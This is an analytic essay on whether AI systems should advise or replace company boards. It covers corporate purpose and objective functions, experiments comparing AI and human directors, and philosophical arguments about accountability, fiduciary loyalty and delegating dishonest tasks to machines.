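Defenders of shareholder primacy point out that shareholders are paid last, after employees, lenders and suppliers, and so have the strongest interest in the business doing well. Contracts and employment law protect employees. A single aim also makes directors easier to judge, since a director who serves everyone can excuse almost any failure by saying that some other group benefited. Stakeholder theorists reply that anyone who affects a company or is affected by it has a claim to be considered. An employee may spend twenty years learning skills that only one employer needs, and no contract covers everything that could go wrong in that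 time.

*The social purpose of corporations*, by Hsieh, Meyer and colleagues, distinguishes a company's social purpose, which is what it contributes to society's goals, from its corporate purpose, which is what it should actively pursue. Debates about corporate governance often confuse the two. Separating them allows a better argument for shareholder primacy than the claim that only shareholders matter. A bakery can feed a town while its owner thinks only about profit, as long as prices and laws make feeding the town profitable. If it is legal and profitable to sell bread that makes people ill, a human baker may still refuse. An automated bakery would sell it unless someone had thought to instruct it not to.

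The law leaves directors a lot of room to decide whose interests to serve. Fisch and Solomon, two American law professors, wrote on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog (2020) that they had found limited support for the claim that the law requires shareholder primacy, at least outside takeovers and deals in which insiders have a personal interest. But even where directors may consider employees, they don't have to. Ahern draws her models of corporate purpose from the ways common-law countries define the duty to act in a company's best interests, and she asks what each model would do for employees whom a board wants to replace with AI.

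Directors' duty to act in the company's interests gives employees little protection. The statutes in Australia, Ireland and South Africa don't mention employees in this duty, though directors are free to consider them. The Canadian and New Zealand statutes expressly allow directors to do so, and New Zealand's government has proposed removing that wording. British directors must "have regard to" employees' interests while promoting the company's success for its shareholders. Ahern thinks a British board that replaced staff with AI would probably be safe from challenge if its minutes recorded even the most cursory consideration of those interests. India's statute is the most generous to employees, listing them beside shareholders without ranking them, but it leaves directors to decide what to do when interests conflict. In most of these countries, employees cannot themselves sue to enforce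 the duty.

A board that chooses to be generous may not be able to bind its successors to that choice. *Incorporating Purpose*, a study of new legal forms for companies, concludes that traditional company law neither protects a purpose nor makes it enforceable over time, because shareholders control any goals beyond profit and appoint the managers.

Ahern places more hope in reputation and morale. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to replace 45 call-centre workers with a chatbot that one long-serving employee had spent years helping to train, a literal case of using a person as an input. The bank reversed the plan and admitted to mistakes over respect and support. Reputation works best, however, when people can tell the story in a sentence. A company that just stops hiring attracts much less attention, and Ahern cites research on "AI-masking", in which companies understate how much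 AI they use to avoid scrutiny. She also worries that investors who use AI to analyse company news almost instantly could push boards towards short-term results and away from the interests of anyone else.

Ahern considers whether AI agents might themselves count as stakeholders. They fit the usual definition surprisingly well, because they affect the company and the company affects them. She thinks it is too early to treat them as stakeholders, and that an agent's interest would be in doing its assigned tasks efficiently, which would usually favour the shareholders. A definition that might include AI agents is probably too broad to settle whom those agents should serve.

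### Stating the goal in advance

Human directors rarely have to settle whom the company is for. German law requires the management board of a stock corporation to act in the "best interests of the company". The members can work out what this means one decision at a time, and two of them can vote the same way for incompatible reasons.

Armour and Eidenmüller argue that a fully automated company could not work like this. An algorithm precisely and thoroughly optimises whatever goal people give it, so somebody has to decide beforehand how much the share price matters and over what period, which other goals count, how to resolve conflicts between them, and what the company must never do. With an algorithm in charge, self-serving managers become less of a concern, and choosing the right goal becomes the main problem.

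They also observe that the task is easier where the law sets a single financial target than where a company has to serve several groups. This creates a risk, which they do not spell out, that a company might adopt shareholder primacy because it is simpler to program, without anyone having argued that it is right.

An invented example shows what stating a goal involves. A company has an ageing plant. If it closes the plant and moves production elsewhere, it earns 12 million a year and 400 people lose their jobs. If it converts the plant to a new product, it earns 10 million a year and 50 people lose their jobs. Let *v* be the amount of profit per year that the company would give up to save one job. The two options are then worth:

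- Closing: 12 million − 400*v*
- Converting: 10 million − 50*v*

The two options are equal when 350*v* = 2 million, so *v* is about 5,700. A company should convert the plant if it values a job at more than 5,700 a year, and close it otherwise. If the objective function contains only profit, *v* is zero and the system will recommend closing, even if the function's author left jobs out only because they were hard to price.

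The choice of period also matters. Suppose the extra 2 million would continue for ten years, but everyone who lost a job would find a comparable one after two. Closing now then gains 20 million in total and loses 700 additional years of employment (350 people for two years each), so closing is the better choice if the board values a year of employment at less than about 28,600, instead of 5,700. A board that valued a job at 10,000 a year would convert the plant on the first calculation and close it on the second.

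Some people will object to the whole exercise because, as Kant thought, people have a dignity that has no equivalent, whereas things have a price. But *v* is the price of a job, not a person, and any board that chooses between these options implies a range for it, even if nobody calculates it. The calculation does leave out some obligations. For example, the company may have promised the town ten years ago that the plant would stay open, and a promise is not just another quantity to add. One could instead give the system a fixed rule, such as never cutting more than 100 jobs at one site. That respects the idea that some things aren't for sale, but somebody has to be able to notice when the rule has become absurd, because the system would keep the plant open even if closing it earned 200 million and paid for everyone's retirement.

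Armour and Eidenmüller wrote before companies could instruct a language model in ordinary words. A board can now tell an AI system to act in the company's best interests with due regard for employees, which is as vague as the German statute. The system will still recommend closing or converting the plant, so it must in effect trade jobs against profit at some rate, but nobody has chosen that rate or written it down. The board could estimate it by presenting the case many times with different profits and job losses and finding where the recommendation changes. If it changes at 5,000 with one wording and 40,000 with another, the board has not given the system a stable goal.

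### Can an explicit goal be an improvement?

Companies pursued narrow metrics long before they had AI, and law schools did the same in response to a magazine's rankings. The human directors of the company in the example might also have closed the plant without giving any weight to jobs, and recorded that they had done so "after careful consideration". Nobody outside the boardroom could have shown otherwise. If *v* is written into an objective function, a union, journalist or shareholder who reads it can point out that *v* is zero and demand a reason.

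Fisch and Solomon, in *Should Corporations Have a Purpose?*, make a similar case for corporate purpose in general. If a company states a purpose that others can measure and enforce, people can decide whether to deal with it and can bargain over the terms. Suppose the company in the plant example publishes that it values a job at 5,000 a year. Closing is then better than converting by only 250,000 a year (2 million minus 350 times 5,000). A union that knew this could offer slightly more than that in savings and keep 350 people in work. Without the number, it would have to guess whether the gap was 250,000 or the full 2 million.

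The same example explains why companies might keep such numbers secret, since a union that doesn't know the gap may offer more than it needs to. Armour and Eidenmüller propose a partial remedy for companies that algorithms fully control. Founders would have to declare, when registering the company, that its goals fall within a range the law permits, and the state would wind up a company that strayed outside it. Armour and Eidenmüller expect fierce public argument about what the range should be, and ask whether anyone would want a self-driving corporation to run a nuclear power plant mainly to raise its short-term share price. The public would learn from the declaration roughly what a company is for, but not the value of *v*. The remedy also wouldn't apply to human boards that rely on an AI system for advice, which are much more common.

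Publishing the objective also makes Nguyen's problem harder to avoid. Outsiders can enforce only what they can measure, and the number they enforce may replace what they cared about. A company that has publicly committed to valuing each job at 6,000 a year would convert the plant and keep 350 more people employed. It could then cut their breaks, monitor their conversations and change their shifts at two hours' notice without lowering its score, because the function includes the number of jobs but not their quality. The directors would find out about these conditions only if they talked to the workers, and could fix them only if they had kept the power to change the function.

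## Would an AI decide better than a board?

Once a board has settled what its company is for, the directors still have to work out which acquisition, chief executive or plant closure serves that purpose. An AI system might make those choices better than they do, and some experiments support this. AI models have beaten experienced managers at predicting which new products will raise money, and a simulated AI board has outscored human boards. But each experiment covers only part of a director's job, and nobody seems to have compared an AI system with a working board across the full range of the board's decisions.

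### Where boards fall short

Most outside directors work part-time and see the company a few days a year. Kourabas and Tsang list three constraints long thought to keep boards from monitoring managers well: too little time, too little information and the wrong mix of members. AI could help with the first two, since software can run continuously and read every document the company produces.

The shortage of information is probably the more serious problem. Larcker, Seru and colleagues (2025) write in *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* that managers choose what the board sees and how to frame it, and that directors may rely on this material unless something alerts them to a problem. They cite a 2004 Deloitte study that found a surprising gap between the information directors considered important and the information they received. The International Bar Association points out that this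 makes directors dependent on the executives they oversee. If a chief executive badly wants an acquisition, the board may never see the least favorable forecast. A director could find that forecast with an AI tool that searches the company's records, without asking the chief executive.

Larcker and colleagues expect AI to narrow the information gap between management and the board, but some of their observations suggest it will narrow less than one might hope. Companies that gave directors much more information found that preparing for meetings took longer, because everyone expected directors to know more. So AI may give directors more information but leave them shorter of time, unless they let the software do the reading. Executives can also use AI to rehearse a presentation and find its weak points before the board does. And if management decides which records the directors' tool may search,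 the board will depend on management nearly as much as before.

Self-interest is another problem. Nanyang Technological University (2026) lists directors' egos, personal agendas and career concerns among the weaknesses of boards, and suggests that algorithms could help because they don't have these in the way people do. Unlike a chatbot, a director who hopes for another term has a reason not to annoy the chief executive. But a chief executive might find it much easier to edit one chatbot's prompt than to find eight compliant directors.

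### Choosing directors by algorithm

The most careful evidence on self-interest comes from how boards choose new members. Shareholders usually vote on a list the existing board drew up, and nearly everyone on it wins. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means complained in 1932 that managers could "virtually dictate their own successors". In *Selecting Directors Using Machine Learning*, Erel, Stern and colleagues (2021) asked whether an algorithm could identify bad choices before companies made them.

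The researchers scored directors by shareholders' votes. For each new independent director of a large American company, they took the percentage of votes in the director's favour, subtracted the average for everyone up for re-election to the same board, and averaged the result over the director's first three years. They trained several machine-learning models on 18,476 appointments from 2000 to 2011, using only facts that the nominating committee could have known. Then they tested the models' predictions on 5,578 appointments from 2012 to 2014.

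The predictions held up fairly well. XGBoost, one of the two best methods, combines many simple decision trees. The 1% of directors it ranked lowest later received 3.1 percentage points less support than their boards' average, and the 1% it ranked highest received 1.2 points more. An ordinary regression could not distinguish the two groups. Investors' reactions also seemed to match the algorithm's rankings, even before any vote. In the three days around an appointment, shares did 1.94% worse than expected if the algorithm ranked the new director in the bottom tenth, and 0.75% better if it ranked the director in the top tenth.

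To test whether boards could have found better directors, Erel and colleagues built a pool of alternatives for each appointment from people who joined the board of a smaller company within 100 miles in the same year or so. These people were evidently willing to serve on a board in the area, and would probably have accepted a seat at a bigger company. Directors whom the algorithm placed in the bottom tenth ranked on average at the 23rd percentile of their pool, and those it placed in the top tenth ranked at the 80th. The predictably unpopular directors were more often men, sat on more boards and had larger networks than the people the algorithm would have picked. Companies with weak governance chose them more often, which fits the theory that boards make these choices out of self-interest and not just by mistake. The boards that would gain most from such an algorithm are therefore probably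 the least inclined to use it.

The study by Erel and colleagues is good evidence that boards make avoidable mistakes, but weaker evidence that an algorithm would choose better boards. New directors receive about 95% of the vote on average, so someone with 92% still wins easily, and shareholders sometimes vote against a director for being right about something unpopular. A model trained on votes from 2000 to 2011 learns shareholders' preferences in those years, including any prejudices. The alternative candidates earned their votes at smaller companies and might have done worse at larger ones. Erel and colleagues emphasise that algorithms should complement human judgement, not replace it.

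### Forecasting

Choosing a director is largely a matter of prediction, and so is much of a board's other work. Before paying $400 million for a rival, a board wants to know whether the rival's customers will stay and what the rival will earn in five years. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested AI on a smaller version of this problem.

In the autumn of 2025, researchers selected 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays in advance for new products. All had launched after the models' training ended, and the fundraising was still under way, so no model could have memorised the results. An AI model condensed each campaign into about 500 words and removed the product's name. About twenty language models then compared every project with every other project, in both orders, and predicted which would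 raise more. A group of 346 managers, recruited online, shared the same comparisons, making about three each. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper while being filmed.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best investor got 67% right (the paper's introduction gives roughly 60%), the managers collectively 56% and the weakest investor 52%.

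The headline comparison slightly favors AI because it sets the best of some twenty models against the best of three investors. On the study's main measure, the rank correlation between predictions and results, the best model scored 0.74 and the best investor 0.45, a large gap that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some models that excelled on other tests did badly here, so a board that bought a system on its reputation might have got a mediocre forecaster. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 more projects, without human participants, and found broadly similar results for the models.

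The managers did much better when judged by how much money their top picks raised. The five projects they collectively ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most, while the best investor's five raised only 50%. The managers were poor at sorting mediocre projects but good at spotting the few big successes, which matters more to someone with money to invest. Several models did well on both measures.

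Even after these deductions, the study is hard to dismiss. When Csaszar and colleagues combined Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, the correlation with the actual results fell from 0.74 to 0.67, which challenges the view that a person and a machine together must beat either alone. They warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a human who has the final say over a good machine forecast mostly adds errors. This result comes from merging two separate rankings, and a conversation between a person and a model could turn out better or worse.

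One experiment suggests that an AI would decide worse than a board. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip company Nvidia one month ahead. Each participant then either consulted ChatGPT alone or talked to other participants in a small group, and made a second forecast. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports that participants were assigned at random. The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average and became less accurate, while those who talked in groups lowered theirs by $2.20 and became more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a forecast with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence.

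This does not contradict the Kickstarter result, because that study tested models alone and this one tested people who had just consulted a model. The evidence here is also weaker. The version of ChatGPT had no current market data. Everyone forecast the same share, so if Nvidia's price had jumped that month, the ChatGPT users' optimism would have looked like insight. People may have given decimals only because they copied a number from the screen. No group had both ChatGPT and colleagues, although a board would normally have both. The finding I would expect to hold with better models is that people became more cautious after talking to each other but not after talking to a chatbot.

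A forecast covers only part of a director's work. It indicates what will probably happen if the company takes an action, but people still have to think of the action, carry it out, and decide how much they care about each result. Some strategy scholars, whom Csaszar and colleagues discuss, argue that the best strategies come from new theories that no data yet supports. The Kickstarter test could not settle whether these scholars are right, because other people had already invented the products. Ranking a Kickstarter project also does not change it, whereas a competitor may cut its prices as soon as a board decides to enter its market.

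### Simulated companies and boards

Games can test a longer series of decisions. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) summarises a simulation of the car industry that researchers ran in 2024 with 344 human players. According to The Lowdown Blog's *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (2024), a repost of the researchers' article, each round represented a financial year and offered more than 500,000 combinations of decisions. Players tried to maximise the company's market value and avoid dismissal by a virtual board for as long as possible. GPT-4o then played the same game, and the researchers compared it with the two best students and two executives.

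In a business game described in heise online's *AI as boss*, GPT-4o beat the human players on almost every measure, but the virtual board dismissed it sooner than any of the students. It had pursued fast growth and coped badly when the game simulated a pandemic slump. The best students had pursued growth more carefully and kept some room to adapt.

GPT-4o is now an old model, so its score is weak evidence of how a current one would play. Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Allen and McDonald in which language models outperformed people in a simplified business simulation. But the older result illustrates a problem with nearly all such tests, because a decision-maker can be better most of the time and still be a bad choice. Suppose a human board earns 2 million on each of 100 decisions, while an AI system earns 3 million on 99 of them and loses 150 million on the other. The board finishes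 with 200 million and the system with 147 million. A trial of 30 of those decisions, chosen at random, would have a 70% chance of missing the loss.

A real board meeting also lacks the score that a game provides, so Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, asked assessors to judge the meeting itself. The columnist Stefan Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, gives a fuller account of the experiment, run by researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton. Six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots received the same agenda and business problem to discuss. Human experts and AI assessors then rated all seven boards on eight criteria, including the quality of the decision, the use of facts, the fairness of the process and the performance of the chair.

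The AI board did better on almost everything. Both kinds of assessor found that the humans kept going over the options without settling on a strategy. The humans also made little use of the documents they had received beforehand, while the chatbots cited figures from them and reconciled discrepancies as they went. The AI board did worse on the informal and personal side of governance, such as building trust.

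The human experts largely agreed with the AI assessors, so AI bias toward AI-written text cannot explain the whole result. But there was only one AI board, and nobody carried out its decision to see what happened. A clear resolution with targets and next steps will impress an assessor even if the strategy is wrong, and hesitation is sometimes the right response to a hard case. The human participants might have read their papers more carefully if their own money or reputation had been at stake, although real directors often skim too.

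*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* concludes in its abstract that AI boards will not replace human ones but can already help companies rehearse discussions and find blind spots. It also mentions a poll in which 94% of 500 chief executives thought AI could give better advice than at least one of their directors. A chief executive needs only one weak director to think so, and chief executives are not neutral judges of directors, who can dismiss them.

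### A year in a real company

For *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, Stadler and Reeves (2025) took ChatGPT into the executive meetings of Giesswein, an Austrian wool shoe maker with about $85 million in annual revenue. Over a year from October 2023, its executives were deciding whether to close their Austrian factory, sell another in Slovakia and enter the American market. The researchers tried three ways of using ChatGPT: giving it the agenda beforehand, asking it questions during the discussion, and consulting it afterwards about points the executives had raised. They then interviewed the two brothers who run the company.

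When the researchers typed in only the agenda or the executives' questions, the brothers found ChatGPT's answers commonplace. They found it much more useful when an adviser with experience of strategy, but no special knowledge of the company, guided the conversation. The biggest benefit, an unexpected one, came from the awkward pauses while ChatGPT produced its lists. The executives had worked together for decades and could almost finish each other's sentences, and the pauses made them stop and think. This helped most when they discussed the factory, which had stood at the company's headquarters for more than 50 years and was hard for any of them to talk about calmly.

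The same lists also did some harm. Before one announcement, ChatGPT produced a long list of matters to deal with but left out the legal implications. The executives found a solution afterwards, but they might normally have thought of these implications themselves. They had begun to trust the lists to be complete, which Stadler and Reeves call a "completeness illusion". This differs from a chatbot inventing facts, because every item on the list may have been correct. A better model would leave out less, but people would probably check its lists less often.

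The Giesswein case is valuable evidence because the decisions were real. However, the researchers measured only what two people thought of the process, so the case cannot show that the decisions were better. It is also unclear how much ChatGPT itself contributed, since a strategy consultant who interrupted the meetings with a printed checklist might have helped almost as much.

### One program in place of several directors

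None of these experiments comes close to testing Petrin's "fused boards", which a single program would run. The most detailed attempt to design something similar may be Romanova's 2025 dissertation at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods*. Her model for an autonomous management system combines legal rules that computers can apply, artificial training data, game theory for choosing a strategy, and methods for explaining the system's decisions.

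Romanova also argues that such systems will spread for economic reasons. Companies with effective AI management will be more competitive, so they will have more money to improve it, which will make them more competitive still. This argument works only if AI management is better to begin with. Her prototype deals with much narrower tasks, such as checking data on the gender balance of a board and detecting the kind of manipulation of subsidiaries' values that took place at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Detecting a known type of fraud would be useful to any audit committee, but it doesn't show that an AI could decide whether to sell a subsidiary.

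A single program would also remove the disagreement between directors. A study of chief financial officers suggests that having the program play several directors at once may not restore it well. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 imitate the officers who gave 6,075 answers to a survey between 2002 and 2025. The model predicted how optimistic each one had been about the American economy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its answers matched the real ones reasonably well, but in a typical quarter they were about 25% less spread out.

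How much disagreement was lost depended heavily on what the model knew about each person. When it had the person's earlier answers, the spread of opinions was about 90% of the spread among humans. When it had only a profile of the executive and the company, that fell to about 26%. A simulated board of eight whose members have job titles but no personal histories might therefore offer roughly as many different opinions as two people. Graham and colleagues studied how well the model imitated opinions, not whether the opinions were right. Less disagreement is an improvement if the outliers are usually wrong, but a board often needs them most when everyone else has missed something.

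### Comparing like with like

Arguments for replacing directors with AI tend to compare real directors with an idealized system. The directors skim their papers and protect their friends, while the system reads everything, has no interests of its own and makes no mistakes. The law professors Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche call this mistake the "tech nirvana fallacy". A real system has access only to the records someone has connected to it, and its supplier has its own interests. Larcker and colleagues warned in 2025 that such a system may also fill gaps in its knowledge with data that does not apply.

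Defenders of human boards often make the opposite mistake of comparing AI with an ideal board. They object that AI lacks wisdom, moral courage and independence, but most directors don't show these qualities consistently either. Enron's board, for example, failed to prevent the fraud that led to the company's collapse. An AI system that misses one serious risk in ten may sound alarming, but its error rate should be compared with that of the directors, which few companies have ever measured.

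A company could make a fairer comparison without giving AI any power. For two years, it could give an AI system the same papers as the directors and have both record, before each vote, what they would do and what they expect to happen. If the company buys a rival, it can later check whose forecast of the rival's sales was more accurate. The recommendations are much harder to compare. If the directors vote to buy and the system recommended against it, the company can see what happened after the purchase but not what would have happened without it. It could still learn from comparing their reasons, provided the directors wrote theirs down before seeing the system's.

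## If an AI decided better, would it be right to let it decide?

Suppose a company runs the two-year comparison and the AI system clearly wins. Its forecasts were more accurate, its reasons held up, and the directors admit that they should have followed it. There is then an obvious argument for putting it in charge:

1. A board ought to bring about the decisions that best serve the company's purpose.
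2. The system makes those decisions better than the board does.
3. Whoever decides best ought to have the power to decide.
4. So the board ought to give the system that power.

Even if premise 2 is true, premise 3 is doubtful, and people reject it in other areas of life. A retired judge might settle a quarrel between two neighbours more wisely than they could, but she has no right to impose a settlement. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows better should therefore be in charge. Montagnani and Passador similarly think that the main challenge of algorithmic decisions on boards is how to justify them, more than whether the technology is competent.

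The first two premises support a weaker conclusion, that directors who know the system is usually right need a good reason to overrule it, because they look after other people's money. But directors who follow its advice nearly every time are still relying on it rather than delegating to it, because they can stop whenever they choose. A further argument is needed to show that they would be right to give up the power to stop.

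### Reckoning and judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment*, Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes two kinds of intelligence. Reckoning is calculation, at which computers excel. Judgement is calm deliberation that suits the situation and rests on ethical commitment. A *Philosophy Now* review of the book likens judgement to the ancient Greek idea of *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. Deciding whether a company may close a plant and break an old promise to the town calls for judgement.

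Applied to boards, the distinction gives this argument:

1. Only something capable of judgement should make governance judgements.
2. AI systems can reckon but cannot judge.
3. So AI systems should not make governance judgements.

Judgement in Smith's sense requires commitment, and a system might produce exactly what a committed person would say without being committed to anything. A sensible answer from a language model about a promise to a town would therefore not refute him, though no model could give one when his book came out in 2019.

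This makes premise 2 hard to disprove but makes the argument depend more on premise 1. If a committed board and an uncommitted system would make identical decisions, it is not obvious why a shareholder should prefer the board. Boards need good decisions, whatever produces them, just as drivers need a bridge that stays up, whether or not the design software cared about them.

A defender of premise 1 could say that commitment matters in situations nobody planned for. A director who cares whether the pensions are safe may notice an odd footnote and ring the scheme's trustees without being told to. This is plausible, but it is a claim about performance, and a system that reliably followed up odd footnotes would disprove it.

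A better defence is that people can disagree about whether closing a plant was a success even when they know everything that followed, whereas a bridge either stands or falls. Anyone who asks only for good decisions has already judged what counts as good, or has let someone else judge it. People therefore have to make that judgement, and make it again when circumstances change. This supports a weaker version of premise 1, that someone capable of judgement must decide what the company's decisions are meant to achieve, but it doesn't show that a person must make every decision.

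### Can a machine be accountable?

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, offers a different reason for keeping AI systems out of charge. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way but has no inner experience. Véliz imagines "moral zombies", who give to charity and betray their friends without ever feeling pleasure, pain or remorse. She thinks algorithms are like them in the limited range of tasks that they take over from people. By "accountable" she means morally answerable and open to blame. Her argument needs a fifth premise to apply to boards:

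1. Only a being that can act for moral reasons can be accountable for a decision.
2. A being that cannot feel cannot act for moral reasons.
3. AI systems cannot feel.
4. So AI systems cannot be accountable.
5. Power over people's livelihoods should rest only with someone accountable.
6. So it should not rest with an AI system.

Premise 2 is the most disputed. Véliz argues that understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing from experience what pain is like. For a system that feels nothing, values are at most items on a list, perhaps weighted by importance. A system told never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate a child. Its programmers could add an exception for vaccines, but the system would fail again in the next case they had not foreseen. She also cites psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and discuss moral arguments, but feel no guilt and so, in her view,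 cannot appreciate morality.

People now argue with language models every day, and the models often change their answers, so part of Véliz's case is out of date. She wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only programme it. But the models may also change their answers in response to a bad argument, or to someone who just insists. A board could test this by answering a recommendation to close a plant with a sound objection and, in a separate session, with an equally confident but wrong one. If both change the recommendation, the system is responding to pressure rather than reasons. Passing the test would not satisfy Véliz, because a system could pass it without feeling anything.

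In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) rejects premise 2. He proposes three conditions for holding something responsible, none of which mentions feeling. It must be able to judge right and wrong and act on those judgements, must have the information it needs to do so, and must control its choices.

List's main argument is that people already hold companies responsible, although a company feels nothing. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thinks treating the company itself as responsible might have avoided this. Well-organised companies have ethics committees and compliance departments, so outsiders can challenge what they do and get a reasoned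 reply. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such companies "conversable". List suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. He argues that if a company can be responsible, a computer could be too, though he doesn't claim that any existing system qualifies.

One could object that companies respond to moral reasons only because the people in them do. List replies that it doesn't matter how a company comes to have this ability, so long as the company as a whole has it. That may be true of companies, but their example gives much less support to an AI board, because the directors are a large part of what makes a company able to answer for itself. If software replaces them, it is no longer clear that the company can do so, and citing it as an example would assume what List needs to prove.

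Premise 5 is also too strong, because the person or thing that decides might not need to be accountable if someone else is accountable for the decision. List would allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are themselves fit to bear responsibility, or if legal representatives take on all of it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his article, calls the demand for moral AI too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. Véliz worries more that if people start to blame algorithms, those who designed, commissioned and supervised them will escape blame. She thinks locking up a robot would be only for show.

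Under the weaker version of premise 5, a board could let a system make decisions if a named person had accepted responsibility for the results. The problem of responsibility gaps is whether anyone can fairly accept responsibility for decisions they could not foresee.

### What employees are owed

So far the arguments have concerned the nature of the machine. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson starts instead from the people who have to obey. In *Private Government* (2017), she argues that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, and that it is private when those who take the orders have no say in how it runs. By this definition, most employees live under a private government at work. Anderson was writing about human bosses, but her account suggests an argument about AI:

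1. Whoever runs a company has authority over its employees.
2. People under authority are owed reasons for decisions that seriously affect them, from someone they can challenge.
3. An AI system cannot be that someone.
4. So an AI system should not have the final say in decisions that seriously affect employees.

The usual objection to this way of thinking is that employees can leave. Anderson replies that Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. Leaving is also much harder for a 55-year-old machinist in a town with one factory than for a programmer with three job offers. Shareholders' consent doesn't settle the matter either, because even if 90% of them voted to let an AI system manage their investment, the employees wouldn't have agreed to be managed by it.

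Premise 3 is less secure than it looks. To challenge a decision, an employee needs someone to consider the objection, change the decision if the objection is good, and give the actual reasons for it. Human boards often do none of this. A board that closes a plant may send 400 workers the same letter. An AI system could discuss the closure with each worker and revise the plan if one points out that the company replaced the "obsolete" machines in March. Anderson's complaint would apply to the human board at least as much as to the system.

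Giving its real reasons is the hardest of the three for an AI system. A language model can explain a recommendation fluently, but the explanation may not describe what produced the recommendation. Directors also invent reasons afterwards, but an investigator can question them separately and compare their accounts with their emails. Researchers are developing ways to inspect what happens inside a model, and these could eventually work better than cross-examining a director. Until then, an employee has no good way of knowing whether the system's answer has anything to do with why it chose their plant.

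An employee who gets nowhere with a manager can complain to the manager's superiors, but a system in sole charge has no superiors. The argument supports a right to appeal to someone with the power to reverse the decision and the time to consider it properly. A company could grant this right and still let the system make the first decision. The argument is much stronger for dismissals than for the timing of a bond issue, which gives most employees nothing to object to.

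### Loyalty without temptation

Even if employees had such an appeal, shareholders would want to know that the decision-maker was on their side. Some lawyers think AI has an advantage here. Li (2024), in *Artificial Fiduciaries*, argues that reforms such as term limits have struggled to produce truly independent directors, and that fiduciary law is out of date because it assumes a human fiduciary. She proposes giving fiduciary responsibilities to AI systems capable of human-like decisions, which could serve as independent directors. She also considers the standard criticisms, including bias, the difficulty of seeing how a system reached its answer, and the danger of creating a "superdirector".

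A critical response, ECGI's *AI directors and the independence illusion*, calls the logic of her proposal almost tautological. In outline, it runs:

1. A director is truly independent only if personal relationships cannot influence them.
2. Every human being can form such relationships.
3. An AI system cannot.
4. So only an AI system can be a truly independent director.

Premise 1 is far stricter than the courts are. Oxford Law Blogs (2026), which published the same critique, describes how judges in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, decide case by case which ties are too close. In *Tornetta v Musk*, a court found that Tesla directors were not independent because they had taken family holidays with Elon Musk and made very large investments in companies he controlled. In *Beam v Stewart*, moving in the same social circle was not enough to rule out independence.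 These distinctions can look arbitrary, and a judge in the later *Dorsey* case let through a $300 million acquisition that favoured a founder's close friend. Still, judges consider whether a particular tie is likely to distort a particular decision, so a director who is capable of friendship but has no friends in the deal passes their test.

Premise 3 is true only in a narrow sense. An AI system won't become friends with the chief executive, but, like SKAI, it can still depend on the people it is supposed to oversee.

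Beneficiaries need their fiduciary to treat them properly, and resisting temptation is valuable mainly because temptation exists. Some people think an AI system could never be loyal, because loyalty means putting someone else's interests before one's own, and a system with no interests cannot do that. By that reasoning, a safe isn't loyal either, because it is never tempted by the cash inside, yet people who want to protect their cash will choose the safe over a loyal friend.

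The law could take the same approach. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks reports that the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". They propose objective standards, which would apply to what a system does regardless of intent. These could include fiduciary standards when a system does a fiduciary's work.

An AI may be free of human temptations, but a human's ability to care is harder to replace. A trustee who cares about a beneficiary may notice that she has become ill and needs money sooner, although the trust deed doesn't mention illness. Directors constantly face situations that their instructions don't cover. An AI might learn to notice such things without caring, and if it did so reliably, shareholders would have little reason to complain. But Rhee argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* that nothing should run a business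 unless the law can impose duties on it and hold it to account. Standards can describe how an AI director should behave, but a court that found a breach would still need someone to pay, resign or change their behavior.

### Delegating dishonesty

Shareholders appoint independent directors partly so that someone will refuse when an executive proposes something dishonest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether machines refuse such requests, and whether people are more willing to make them to a machine. They ran 13 experiments, most of which used a simple game. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result. They earned one cent for reporting a one and up to six cents for reporting a six, so they could earn more by lying.

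In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a simple program. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number ("if the roll is a three, report a three"). Others chose an honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest set of example reports for it to learn from. A third group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

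About 95% of people were honest when they reported for themselves. About 75% asked for honest reports when they used rules, about 50% when they used examples, and only about 15% when they used the dial. A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results for those who did. The researchers argue that people who write rules have to spell out the lie, while people who set a goal can profit from it without saying what they want done.

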